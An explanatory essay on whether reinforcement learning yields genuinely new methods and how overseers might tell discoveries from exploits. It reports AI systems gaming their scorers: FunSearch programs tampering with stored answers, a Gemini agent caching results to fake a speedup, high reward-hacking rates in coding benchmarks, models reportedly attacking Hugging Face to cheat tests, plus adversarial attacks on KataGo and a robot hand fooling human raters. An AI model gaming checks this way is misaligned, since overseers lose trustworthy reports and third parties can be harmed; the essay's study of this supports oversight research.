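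Because the researchers knew the grammar, they could check every step. The trained model had learned to merge steps. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, the model could rewrite *bae* as *a* in one step. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single steps after about 12,500. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could also have earned it, but they stayed rare.

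Invalid shortcuts were much more common when the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, because imitation doesn't learn from failures as GRPO does. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and six of the failures. Imitation copies the shortcut along with the rest of the successful attempt. GRPO in effect compares the shortcut's rate in successes (25%) with its rate in failures (50%) and makes the shortcut less likely.

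Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with 4 billion parameters, on the task of simplifying circuits built from logic gates. They gave the gates meaningless names so that the model could not recall textbook rules, and first trained it on examples that removed one gate at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the length limit. On four harder levels, where the problems did not fit, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at these levels within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid merged step.

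The trained model also applied a simplification that no example had demonstrated and no training problem had required. It replaced "*X* or (*Y* exclusive-or *Y*)" with *X*, which is valid because *Y* exclusive-or *Y* is always false. It did this correctly on 7 of the 9 circuits where the rule applied.

This is good evidence, with a few reservations, that reinforcement learning can build methods that the starting model practically never used. The circuit experiment compared the trained model with a starting model that had already learned from examples to remove gates one at a time, which may have made merged steps rarer than in the original base model. In both experiments, the starting model might also have solved more problems in single steps if the length limit had allowed longer answers. The method was new more than the answers were, but an overseer who has to check the steps would still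 need to understand the merged ones.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a sharper change, but had less control over what the model had already been trained on. They created a programming language based on Manufactoria, a game about factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, and wrote new puzzles for it. A version of Qwen3-4B already trained to follow instructions failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle of one type. After further training, it solved all of these puzzles.

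Plain reinforcement learning had not achieved this because there were no successes to reinforce. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. On a harder type of puzzle, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

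### A few decisions in each answer

In October, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of an answer come from training in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using the base version of Qwen3-4B and 120 AIME problems. Training raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

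Some of these decisions look trivial. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with this word recovered 35% of the gain. The later choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but pass@1 fell to 4.5% when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, so when the model stops to check seems to matter more than the word itself.

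In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues measured how the models compare with more attempts:

| Percentage of problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The first two rows show the same pattern Yue and colleagues found, with the base model catching up to the trained model at 256 attempts. At that number of attempts, the hybrid did better than the trained model, probably because it kept more of the base model's variety. Its lead over the base model is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

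Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that training creates paths unavailable to the base model. A token that is not the base model's first choice may still be its second. But each such token makes the full text less likely under the base model. A typical hybrid answer had about 6,200 tokens, of which roughly 250 came from the trained model. If the base model gave each of those a probability of 0.3, its probability of choosing all 250 would be about 1 in 10¹³¹. Yet the base model solved as many problems as the trained model in 256 attempts, because many different texts lead to the same answer. Whether the trained model's output is new therefore depends on whether we compare texts, methods or answers, and pass@k compares only answers.

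### Problems that need a different method

Most benchmarks do not show which method a model used. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed *OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark that pairs training problems with test problems according to Boden's types of creativity. In the exploratory pairs, the test problem is a harder version of the training problem. In the compositional pairs, the test problem requires two skills that the model practised separately. In the transformative pairs, the method that works on the training problems fails on the test problem or becomes impractically long.

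One transformative problem asks how many different words of *n* letters one can form from the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, with *n* − 1 copies of each. The training problems encourage the model to list cases by how often each letter appears. It is much quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need *n* copies of one letter. For *n* = 5 this gives 243 − 3 = 240.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems for each setting. Exploratory gains were clear but uneven. Accuracy on one type of logic puzzle rose by 61 points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 points at a harder level, while accuracy on geometry rose by 31 points at the training levels and 8 at the harder one. Compositional results were weaker, and although the model often mastered both skills, it gained about 6 points or less on most problems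 that combined them.

On the transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The only notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the familiar method could still solve. In a setting about matrix rank, training lowered accuracy by 30 points from an initial 70%, apparently because the model now relied more on the method that training had rewarded.

*RL Grokking Recipe*, by an overlapping team, extends the same three categories to programming. The model learned to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined separately practised features, up from almost none before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in code because a program can join two existing modules, whereas the mathematics problems require a new line of reasoning. On transformative problems, such as finding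 starting positions that make the ball repeat its path exactly, the model's success rate stayed near zero.

Both studies rewarded the model only on problems where the familiar method worked, then tested it where that method failed, so neither shows that reinforcement learning can't discover a new method. Abdulsalam and colleagues, by contrast, included training problems that needed shortcuts, so a model that found one earned a reward. The OMEGA problems also contain tricks that their designers already knew. The subtraction trick would be new to a model that found it but familiar to its overseers, so these tests do not measure how often training will surprise an overseer.

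### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different tasks. Yue et al. and Du et al. used ordinary benchmarks, where the base model often had a workable method and training could improve scores by making that method more reliable. The studies that found new strategies used problems on which the starting model's usual approach failed. They also included easier problems or gave partial credit, so that the model could earn some reward early in training.

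The model also needs suitable earlier training. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their pretraining data contained several contractions in a row. Models that had seen longer chains of contractions learned sooner to merge steps. A model that had seen contractions equally often, but more rarely in succession, did not catch up. In the Manufactoria experiments, practice on pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target puzzles, but practice on equally hard number puzzles did not.

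Longer training can help a model find a new strategy, but only if one exists and the model is rewarded for finding it. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, more training reduced pass@256. Du and colleagues saw a modest gain in reasoning after 2,000 further steps, as accuracy ignoring format rose from 30% to 41%. *RL Grokking Recipe* also cites *ProRL*, in which Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training expanded what a model could solve on puzzles the base model was bad at. Anyone who stopped the run early in either the grammar or the Manufactoria experiment would have concluded that training would not produce a new strategy.

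The effect of model size is mostly unknown because nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, many of them released in 2024 or 2025. A larger base model may already be able to produce more solutions, leaving fewer for reinforcement learning to add, or it may have more skills that reinforcement learning can combine into new solutions. These studies cannot show which effect is stronger in the leading models of late 2026.

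The number of attempts in training also matters. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, so the 450 steps before the jump contained about 346,000 attempts. The test of the starting model had used 128 attempts on each of 100 puzzles, or 12,800 in total. A behaviour with a fixed 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt would have about a 12% chance of appearing in the test and about a 97% chance of appearing during those 450 steps. If it scored well, training could then reinforce it.

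Sampling the base model can therefore still give an overseer clear warning of an exploit, but finding none in the samples is only mildly reassuring. Repeating the test during training would help, because a strategy that is very rare at the start may become common enough to detect before it dominates. Cai and colleagues already resample their model between rounds to choose the next problems, and an overseer could check the same samples for unfamiliar methods.

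## Telling a discovery from an exploit

When an overseer samples a model during training and finds an unfamiliar method that scores well, the method could be a discovery or an exploit. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Taken literally, this definition would include some discoveries, because Krenn did not intend his program to entangle the photons' origin. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the strategy must be undesirable. Calling a method reward hacking is therefore partly a judgment about what people wanted, which nobody can determine from the solution alone.

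### Flawed scores and flawed environments

In 2016 OpenAI researchers described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

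Circling can score higher than completing a lap because the targets reappear. Suppose a lap takes two minutes and passes 40 targets worth 10 points each, for 400 points. A circle that hits three targets every six seconds earns 600 points in the same time. If the targets did not reappear, circling would earn only 30 points, and the lap would score higher under the same reward function. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers have to examine a reward function together with its environment.

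CoastRunners can be classified as a case of a flawed score, because the boat stayed within the game's rules and those rules rewarded the wrong thing. In a flawed environment, the score may describe the goal well, but a glitch or omission lets the agent get a high score without doing the task.

Researchers who trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II ran into two exploits. In one version, they rewarded damage to enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The agents stopped killing these units and let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. In another version, the agents left the area where the researchers' software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and fought the battle for them.

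The researchers fixed the second problem by changing how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues say that if the researchers had instead penalised leaving the area, the same behaviour would have counted as exploiting a flawed score. The distinction therefore mainly helps in deciding what to repair.

### FunSearch found both

FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that writes and rewrites programs, made the largest advance in 20 years on one part of a well-known mathematics problem. Some of its programs also exploited the code that scored them.

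The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three of the points lie on a line. On a three-by-three grid, the four points of a two-by-two square in one corner contain no line, but any fifth point completes one. In higher dimensions there are too many possible sets to check.

FunSearch searches through programs for building the sets, rather than through the sets themselves. A language model writes a short program that gives every point a priority, and a fixed procedure uses the priorities to build a set. An evaluator then checks that the set contains no line and scores it. The system keeps the better programs and has the language model write variations on them.

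Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had not expected this to work so well, because their language models were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. The results were programs, so people could read them. The code gave the same priority to points that differed only by a cyclic shift of their coordinates, and the researchers used this symmetry to narrow their later search. The narrower search produced the record improvement in the lower bound, the size that mathematicians know cap sets can reach.

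Novikov also described programs that scored well without solving the problem. Some interfered with the data used for scoring, including the stored correct answer. Others returned unusual outputs that the scoring code handled wrongly. Novikov suspects that systems that run code from a language model are particularly prone to reward hacking, because code can interfere with the test in so many ways.

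An undetected exploit can also ruin the rest of an evolutionary search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later programs, which spreads its exploit through the population. In the paper's system, Vesper, a second agent inspects each program that passes the evaluation, and suspected exploits are barred from becoming parents.

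### Why novelty cannot separate them

Suppose that one of FunSearch's record-breaking programs and one of its cheating programs are equally far from every known program, and that the language model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing either. The two programs are then equally novel by distance, and each has about 20 bits of surprise. Combining novelty with the evaluator's score does not help, because both programs score high. Both could also lie outside the overseer's conceptual space. The learnability condition of Hughes and colleagues does not separate them either, since someone who has studied one exploit can often predict or build others like it.

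Asking what people learn from a solution is more informative. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the FunSearch project, said he learned something from studying its cap set programs. The researchers also learned from the cheating programs, which revealed weaknesses in their scoring code. But this comparison helps tell a discovery from an exploit only if we already know that the project is about cap sets, because a team hired to find weaknesses in scoring code would value the cheating programs more.

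The purpose of a cap set search is easy to state in full. Any large set without a line is a success, however strange the program that built it, so a program can score well without succeeding only through a fault in the scoring code or the system around it. The CoastRunners score left out the purpose, which was to finish the race. The tokamak controller's score left out an unstated limit on the strain the machine could bear. In both cases, only people knew the information that separates a discovery from an exploit, and no measurement of the solution could have recovered it.

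An overseer can try to tell a discovery from an exploit by asking three questions. Does the solution still work when the evaluator or the environment changes? Would the designer endorse it once someone has explained it? Does it depend on something the designer would call a bug? Each question can help identify some exploits, but documented cases show that each can also lead to the wrong conclusion.

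### Changing the evaluator or the environment

This test works well when an exploit depends on a fault in one evaluator or simulator. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a version of the video game *Doom*. The player has to survive monsters that shoot fireballs. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting, and even made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy fails in the real game because it relies on situations that the network models wrongly.

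Rainbow Teaming is a system that searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. It originally used another model to estimate how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search found prompts that led to safe answers that this evaluator scored as unsafe, and its archive filled up with useless prompts. The developers switched to a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to fool.

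Some exploits still work when the simulator is changed. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, selecting those whose centre of mass moved fastest horizontally. He wanted them to walk, but some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Dharna and colleagues report that reinforcement learning later produced closely related body shapes in a different simulator. A tower will fall under any reasonable model of gravity, so changing the simulator does not expose the exploit. Measuring the distance covered in ten minutes would expose it, but an overseer would choose that measure only if they already knew the creatures were supposed to walk.

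Good solutions can also fail the test. When the Diplomacy program Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, it built mainly fleets early in the game. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, says this left the western border weak and worked only if France did not attack. Most French players did not attack, because they thought a German fleet was no threat to them. Predicting what opponents will do is part of Diplomacy, so relying on such predictions is not cheating.

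### Asking the designer

Asking the designer is a direct way to learn a task's purpose, and in simple cases the answer is clear. The researchers who trained an agent to play CoastRunners wanted the boat to finish the race. Dharna and colleagues say that the designers of the hide-and-seek game wanted strategies that a person might try and that didn't exploit flaws in the physics, which rules out box surfing.

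But designers cannot endorse a solution until someone can explain it. If Krenn had had to judge the ten-dimensional state before anyone understood it, he might reasonably have rejected a real result.

Whether a solution is a discovery or an exploit also depends on what the designer is trying to do. Sumeet Batra and colleagues wanted to find as many gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid robot, classified by how long each foot touches the ground. The standard version of the task ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low. They removed this rule to see what would happen, although they assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground. The robot immediately fell over and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and almost no foot contact. This would be a failure for someone who wants a robot that walks, but for Batra and colleagues it was a valid and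 surprising result.

Designers may also disagree or lack relevant knowledge. The tokamak controller's strategy delighted Riedmiller, who worked on the learning algorithm, but worried the physicists responsible for the machine. Asking only the person who wrote the reward function would have given the wrong answer.

### Looking for a bug

If a solution depends on a bug, that is a good sign that it is an exploit. In the hide-and-seek game, the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at a particular angle, which forced the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The designers did not want ramps to pass through walls, so this was an exploit.

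Some of the best-known exploits involve no bug. The designers of CoastRunners presumably meant the targets to reappear, and recovering shields are a normal part of StarCraft II. An overseer who looked only for bugs would have approved both strategies.

In other cases it is unclear what counts as a bug. An early version of the hide-and-seek game had no outer walls, and the hiders learned to pick up a movable wall and run away behind it forever. The program worked as written, but the designers had not considered what would happen on an endless plain. They then added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the play area.

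The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real discovery as a bug. A simulator looks broken when it reports more dimensions than its author thinks possible. If Krenn had changed the program to enforce the supposed limit, the result would have disappeared.

All three questions are easier to answer once someone has worked out how the solution gets its score. Without that explanation, an overseer does not know which part of the environment to vary, what to ask the designer, or where to look for a bug.

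### How often agents find exploits

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often novel solutions and exploits appeared in one set of experiments. The researchers gave seven AI models 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up software or improving a machine learning model. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor starting version, an automatic scorer and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Each model attempted every task three times, and the researchers analysed its best solution to each task, 252 solutions in total. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories based on the code changes and the models' records of their work.

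The largest category contained 111 solutions that combined several established techniques. Sixteen solutions (6.3%) exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, and only three (1.2%) used a novel approach. GPT-5.5 produced half of the solutions that exploited shortcuts. These were 8 of its 36 solutions, or 22%, compared with under 4% for the other six models together.

None of the three novel solutions came from the highest-scoring models. In one, the agent predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things were moving and shifting the previous frame to match. Li and colleagues say all three used familiar components in ways that standard approaches would not suggest.

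The ratio of sixteen to three probably overstates how much more common exploits are than novel solutions. The researchers manually reviewed every candidate for the "novel" label and kept only the clear cases, but they describe no such review for the exploits. They also analysed only the highest-scoring of three attempts, which favours exploits because an exploit inflates the score. Three novel solutions are too few to support a precise rate.

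One shortcut from the same study shows how an exploit can spread between tasks. After finishing one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down lessons for later use, including a technique it called "semantic mocking". On a later task, it had to make a program calculate a digital fingerprint of some data faster. Its program calculated the fingerprint during the untimed warm-up, stored it and returned the stored copy during the timed test. The agent's best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster. Storing results is a legitimate technique for software that often receives the same request, but here it was an exploit because the task was to make the calculation itself faster.

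Rogero collects rates from several other groups, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities; Cursor, which makes a coding tool; and Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave.

| Group | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, May 2026 | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark | About 80% included an attempted reward hack |
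| Cursor, June 2026 | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark | 63% retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one |
| Transluce, August 2026 | Transcripts of real coding sessions | Nearly 2% contained severe cheating |

These percentages are hard to compare because each group counted something different. METR included failed attempts to cheat, Cursor looked only at successes, and Transluce's figure covers only the most serious cases in ordinary use. Cursor's figure also shows that an exploit need not be novel, since the model was copying an existing solution. A programmer might be glad if an assistant found a published fix, but doing so on a benchmark meant to measure problem-solving makes the result meaningless.

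It is also unclear whether more capable models exploit their evaluators more often. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, found the same pattern, except in Claude models, while SpecBench, from May 2026, found less reward hacking in more capable models. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Using another benchmark from May 2026, Kunvar Thaman found that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

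Telling a model what the designer wants does not reliably help. In a 2025 test by METR, a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 95% when told to use only methods the designer likely intended, and 70% when told "Please do not reward hack". Models may also present an exploit as a reasonable solution. Thaman found that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, and suggests that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

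Rates also don't measure severity, and one serious incident can matter more than thousands of shortcuts in a benchmark. For example, Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

### When the loophole is in a law

So far, the designer has usually been a researcher who could say what the task was for. With laws and contracts, people may disagree about whether using a loophole is wrong. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, a study led from King's College London, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in 72 simulated regulatory environments. They based 32 of these on real rules whose loopholes people had found and, in most cases, later closed. Another 20 were synthetic, and the last 20 were versions of the synthetic ones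 set in fictional worlds.

In each environment the model read the rules and scoring criteria, then wrote a plan. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second language model identified the plan's actions, simulated their effects and calculated a score. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, called a patch, to the instructions for the next round. A plan that violated a patch earned nothing. Any other valid plan earned 0.5 points, or 1 point if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 point for its rank among the plans in its group. The list of patches worked somewhat like the archive in novelty search, since it stopped the model from earning rewards with a loophole it had already used.

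For the 32 historical environments, the researchers removed the real amendments from the rules and checked whether the model found the loopholes those amendments addressed. It found 61.25% of the loopholes on average, and 90.85% of its strategies matched at least one amendment. A language model did the matching and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

Training was not the main source of these loopholes. With the same number of sampled plans, the untrained model found 53.75% of the historical loopholes. In the fictional worlds, it found 60.6%, compared with 52.1% for the trained model. This supports sampling a model before training to get early warning of exploits. The model may have read about some of the historical loopholes, which were already public.

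Novelty cannot identify a discovery, as the study's measures again show. Liu and colleagues count a strategy as novel if it matches no known amendment. After they removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of strategies in the historical environments were novel by this definition. But they count any unmatched strategy as a miss when calculating precision. Such a strategy could be a loophole that no regulator has noticed, or a plan that would never work. They acknowledge this and call for feasibility checks.

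In one of the historical environments, which concerns airline tickets, the model's plan included "hidden-city" ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight with a connection at their real destination and skips the last leg. It also advised travellers not to link such bookings to their frequent flyer accounts. An airline would call this an abuse of its prices, while a traveller might see nothing wrong with using only part of a ticket they paid for. Clark (2026) remarks in *Import AI 460* that most people would call such behaviour "gaming the system".

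The three questions give little help here. Hidden-city ticketing works wherever airlines set prices in this way, and it does not depend on a malfunction. The airline would not endorse it, but the airline is not the model's overseer. A traveller who asks a model for the cheapest trip wants something different from the airline that wrote the rules.

In another environment, based on US generic drug law, the patches for the loopholes the model found partly followed the history of real reforms. The earliest stopped drug companies from using several 30-month stays to delay a generic competitor. Congress limited companies to one such stay in 2003. The next patches restricted drug companies from paying competitors to delay their generic products. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can face antitrust scrutiny, but no federal law bans them outright. Later patches limited "product hopping",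 in which a company moves patients to a slightly different version of a drug before generic versions of the old one arrive. Bills in Congress would prohibit this, but none had passed when Liu and colleagues wrote.

Congress, which designed the rules, has passed judgment on the 30-month stays but not on product hopping, where a company could argue that the new version is a real improvement. The study treats both as loopholes, which is reasonable for testing what a model can find but does not settle whether a company may use them.

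When asked to judge its own strategies, the model flagged an average of only 37% of the loopholes it had found, mostly those with an obvious legal or ethical problem.

Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could run this kind of search on a rule before it takes effect, with experts checking each proposed loophole. The regulator would then both oversee the model and write the rule, and could decide what the rule is meant to prevent before anyone has a stake in the answer.

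## Why transformational novelty is harder to evaluate

Regulators who search a draft rule for loopholes still have to judge the plans that come back, and most of what they know about loopholes comes from old ones. Overseers have the same problem with any transformational solution, since it falls outside their conceptual space. The argument that such solutions are harder to evaluate has four steps, and the last follows from the other three:

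1. Evaluators judge solutions by signs of quality that they learned from familiar solutions.
2. A transformational solution lies where nobody has tested those signs.
3. A search keeps the candidates with the highest scores, so it favours candidates whose errors happen to flatter them.
4. Therefore a score overstates value most where the solution is least familiar.

The evolved radio illustrates the first two steps. Engineers treat a steady, repeating signal as a sign that an oscillator works, but nobody had tested whether this holds for a circuit that picks up its signal from elsewhere. Engineers have seen familiar designs fail, so they know what to check in them.

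### How selection inflates a score

The third step is a statistical effect, and we can calculate its size. Suppose the true quality *q* of the candidates follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator adds an error *e*, also normal with mean 0, which is independent of quality and has standard deviation σ. The search sees only the score

*s* = *q* + *e*

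which has a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning candidate's expected score is 3.24 × √(1 + σ²). Only part of that score is quality. Because quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + σ²) of the variation in scores, the winner's expected quality is its score divided by 1 + σ².

With an error of 0.5, the winner scores 3.24 × 1.118 ≈ 3.6 and is worth 3.6/1.25 ≈ 2.9. With an error of 2, it scores 3.24 × 2.236 ≈ 7.2 and is worth 7.2/5 ≈ 1.4.

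| Evaluator's error (σ) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The less accurate evaluator's top candidate scores twice as high but is half as good. The overstatement comes entirely from selecting the highest scorer, because errors average zero for a candidate picked at random. Searching through more candidates raises the winner's score more than its quality. With a million candidates and an error of 2, the score rises by 3.6 points, to 10.9, but quality rises by only 0.7, to 2.2.

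Real searches mix familiar and unfamiliar candidates. Suppose the evaluator's error is 0.5 for 990 familiar candidates and 2 for ten unfamiliar ones. One of the unfamiliar candidates gets the top score about 42% of the time, even though they make up only 1% of the pool. When that happens, the winner is worth about 0.9 on average, while the highest-scoring familiar candidate, which the search discards, is worth about 2.8.

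An overseer who knew the size of the error, σ, could correct for it by dividing each score by 1 + σ². But to estimate σ, the overseer needs past cases in which they eventually learned how good a solution was. Such cases exist for familiar solutions but may not exist for a transformational one.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If many candidates exploit the same fault in a simulator, their errors are not independent, and a whole group of bad solutions will score well together. Extreme errors may also be more common than a normal distribution predicts, which would make the overstatement worse. But unfamiliar solutions may vary more in true quality than familiar ones. If both quality and error have a standard deviation of 2, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates scores about 9.2 but has a true quality of about 4.6. Its score is twice its true quality, yet it is still better than the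 best familiar solution. So the argument doesn't imply that transformational solutions are bad, only that their scores are a less reliable measure of their quality.

Errors may also be larger among the best candidates, the ones a search has to choose between. *Peer review*, a study of risk tolerance among grant reviewers, cites evidence that reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones more reliably than great ones from good ones.

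### The hand in front of the camera

A 2017 experiment shows how a search can exploit a sign that people rely on. Researchers wanted to train a robot hand to grasp objects without writing a reward function. Dharna and colleagues recount that a person repeatedly chose which of two short video clips of the hand looked closer to the goal. The program inferred a reward from these choices and trained the hand to earn it.

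The human judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The robot hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't. A real grasp looks much the same from that viewpoint, so the image had been a reasonable sign of one. The hand's behavior required no intent to deceive, because training reinforced whatever the judges preferred. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

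The grasping example is good evidence that evaluators rely on signs of success and that search finds cases where those signs are misleading. It is weaker evidence about transformational novelty, because everyone involved knew what grasping was and what the picture left out, and would have rejected the trick after one look from the side. An overseer facing an unfamiliar kind of solution may not know which extra view to ask for.

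### Go positions that a superhuman program misjudged

The evaluator can also be a program much better than any human at the task. KataGo, which Shin and colleagues used to grade professional Go moves, learned by playing against itself to estimate each side's chance of winning from the position on the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called adversaries to beat KataGo. Each adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games, so it got better at beating KataGo without necessarily getting better at Go.

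The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule that prevented such passes, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it used a different attack, in which it lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

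This "cyclic" attack also worked when KataGo searched ahead. Search is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of continuations the program examines. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

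The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying its games. Without a computer's help, the expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

These results directly support the second and third steps. KataGo evaluates the positions it usually encounters very well and some rare ones very badly, and an optimiser rewarded only for winning will steer games toward the positions KataGo misjudges. The results probably do not undermine the study of professional play, since professionals were not trying to build such rings. The positions in the attack were unfamiliar only to KataGo. Humans could see what was wrong without changing their idea of the game, so the attack was not transformational for them.

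Adding each failure to the evaluator's training might prevent it from recurring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this and two other defences. KataGo's developer was already starting a small share of the program's practice games from cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other, and built a new Go program on a different type of neural network. The table shows how often the defended programs lost.

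| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known cyclic positions | Never, against the original attack | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Different type of network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All three defences failed against new adversaries, most of which found another version of the cyclic attack. Humans find these versions similar and about equally easy to answer, but a program that had learned to handle one did not reliably handle the next. One adversary instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, which let the adversary revive a dead group. It won 91% of games at 512 visits.

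The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. One adversary that beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took comparatively little computing power, as the attacker's side of the nine rounds used 18 times as much as the defender's. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Until then, an evaluator that passes every known test may still fail the first time someone searches for a new weakness.

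### Does error grow with novelty?

If unfamiliar solutions are harder to judge, judges might disagree about them more. Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot tested this in five experiments, which according to Nautilus covered business pitches from a television show, films at the Sundance festival, abstract art, unusual sandwiches and people's willingness to invest. The University of Utah reports that the more unconventional a film or company was, the wider the range of opinions about it.

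Studies of scientific work have not found that evaluators disagree more about novel work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers for scoring. The spread of scores did not change with a proposal's novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found that reviewers for scientific journals disagreed over novel manuscripts about as much as over conventional ones.

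Different tastes may explain part of the contrast, because two people can disagree about a strange sandwich without either being wrong. Disagreement is also a poor measure of error, because judges who rely on the same misleading sign will make the same mistake. Ten people watching the robot hand from the same angle could all have agreed that it held the object. The scientific studies are therefore evidence against the idea that novelty makes individual judgments more erratic, but they provide little evidence about errors that reviewers share.

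A more direct test is whether judgments learned from old work hold up on new work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The 30-billion-parameter model was right on 82.7% of test pairs from the training period and 83.1% of 904 pairs from 2025, after that period. The paper also found that the trained judgment carried over to fields absent from the training data.

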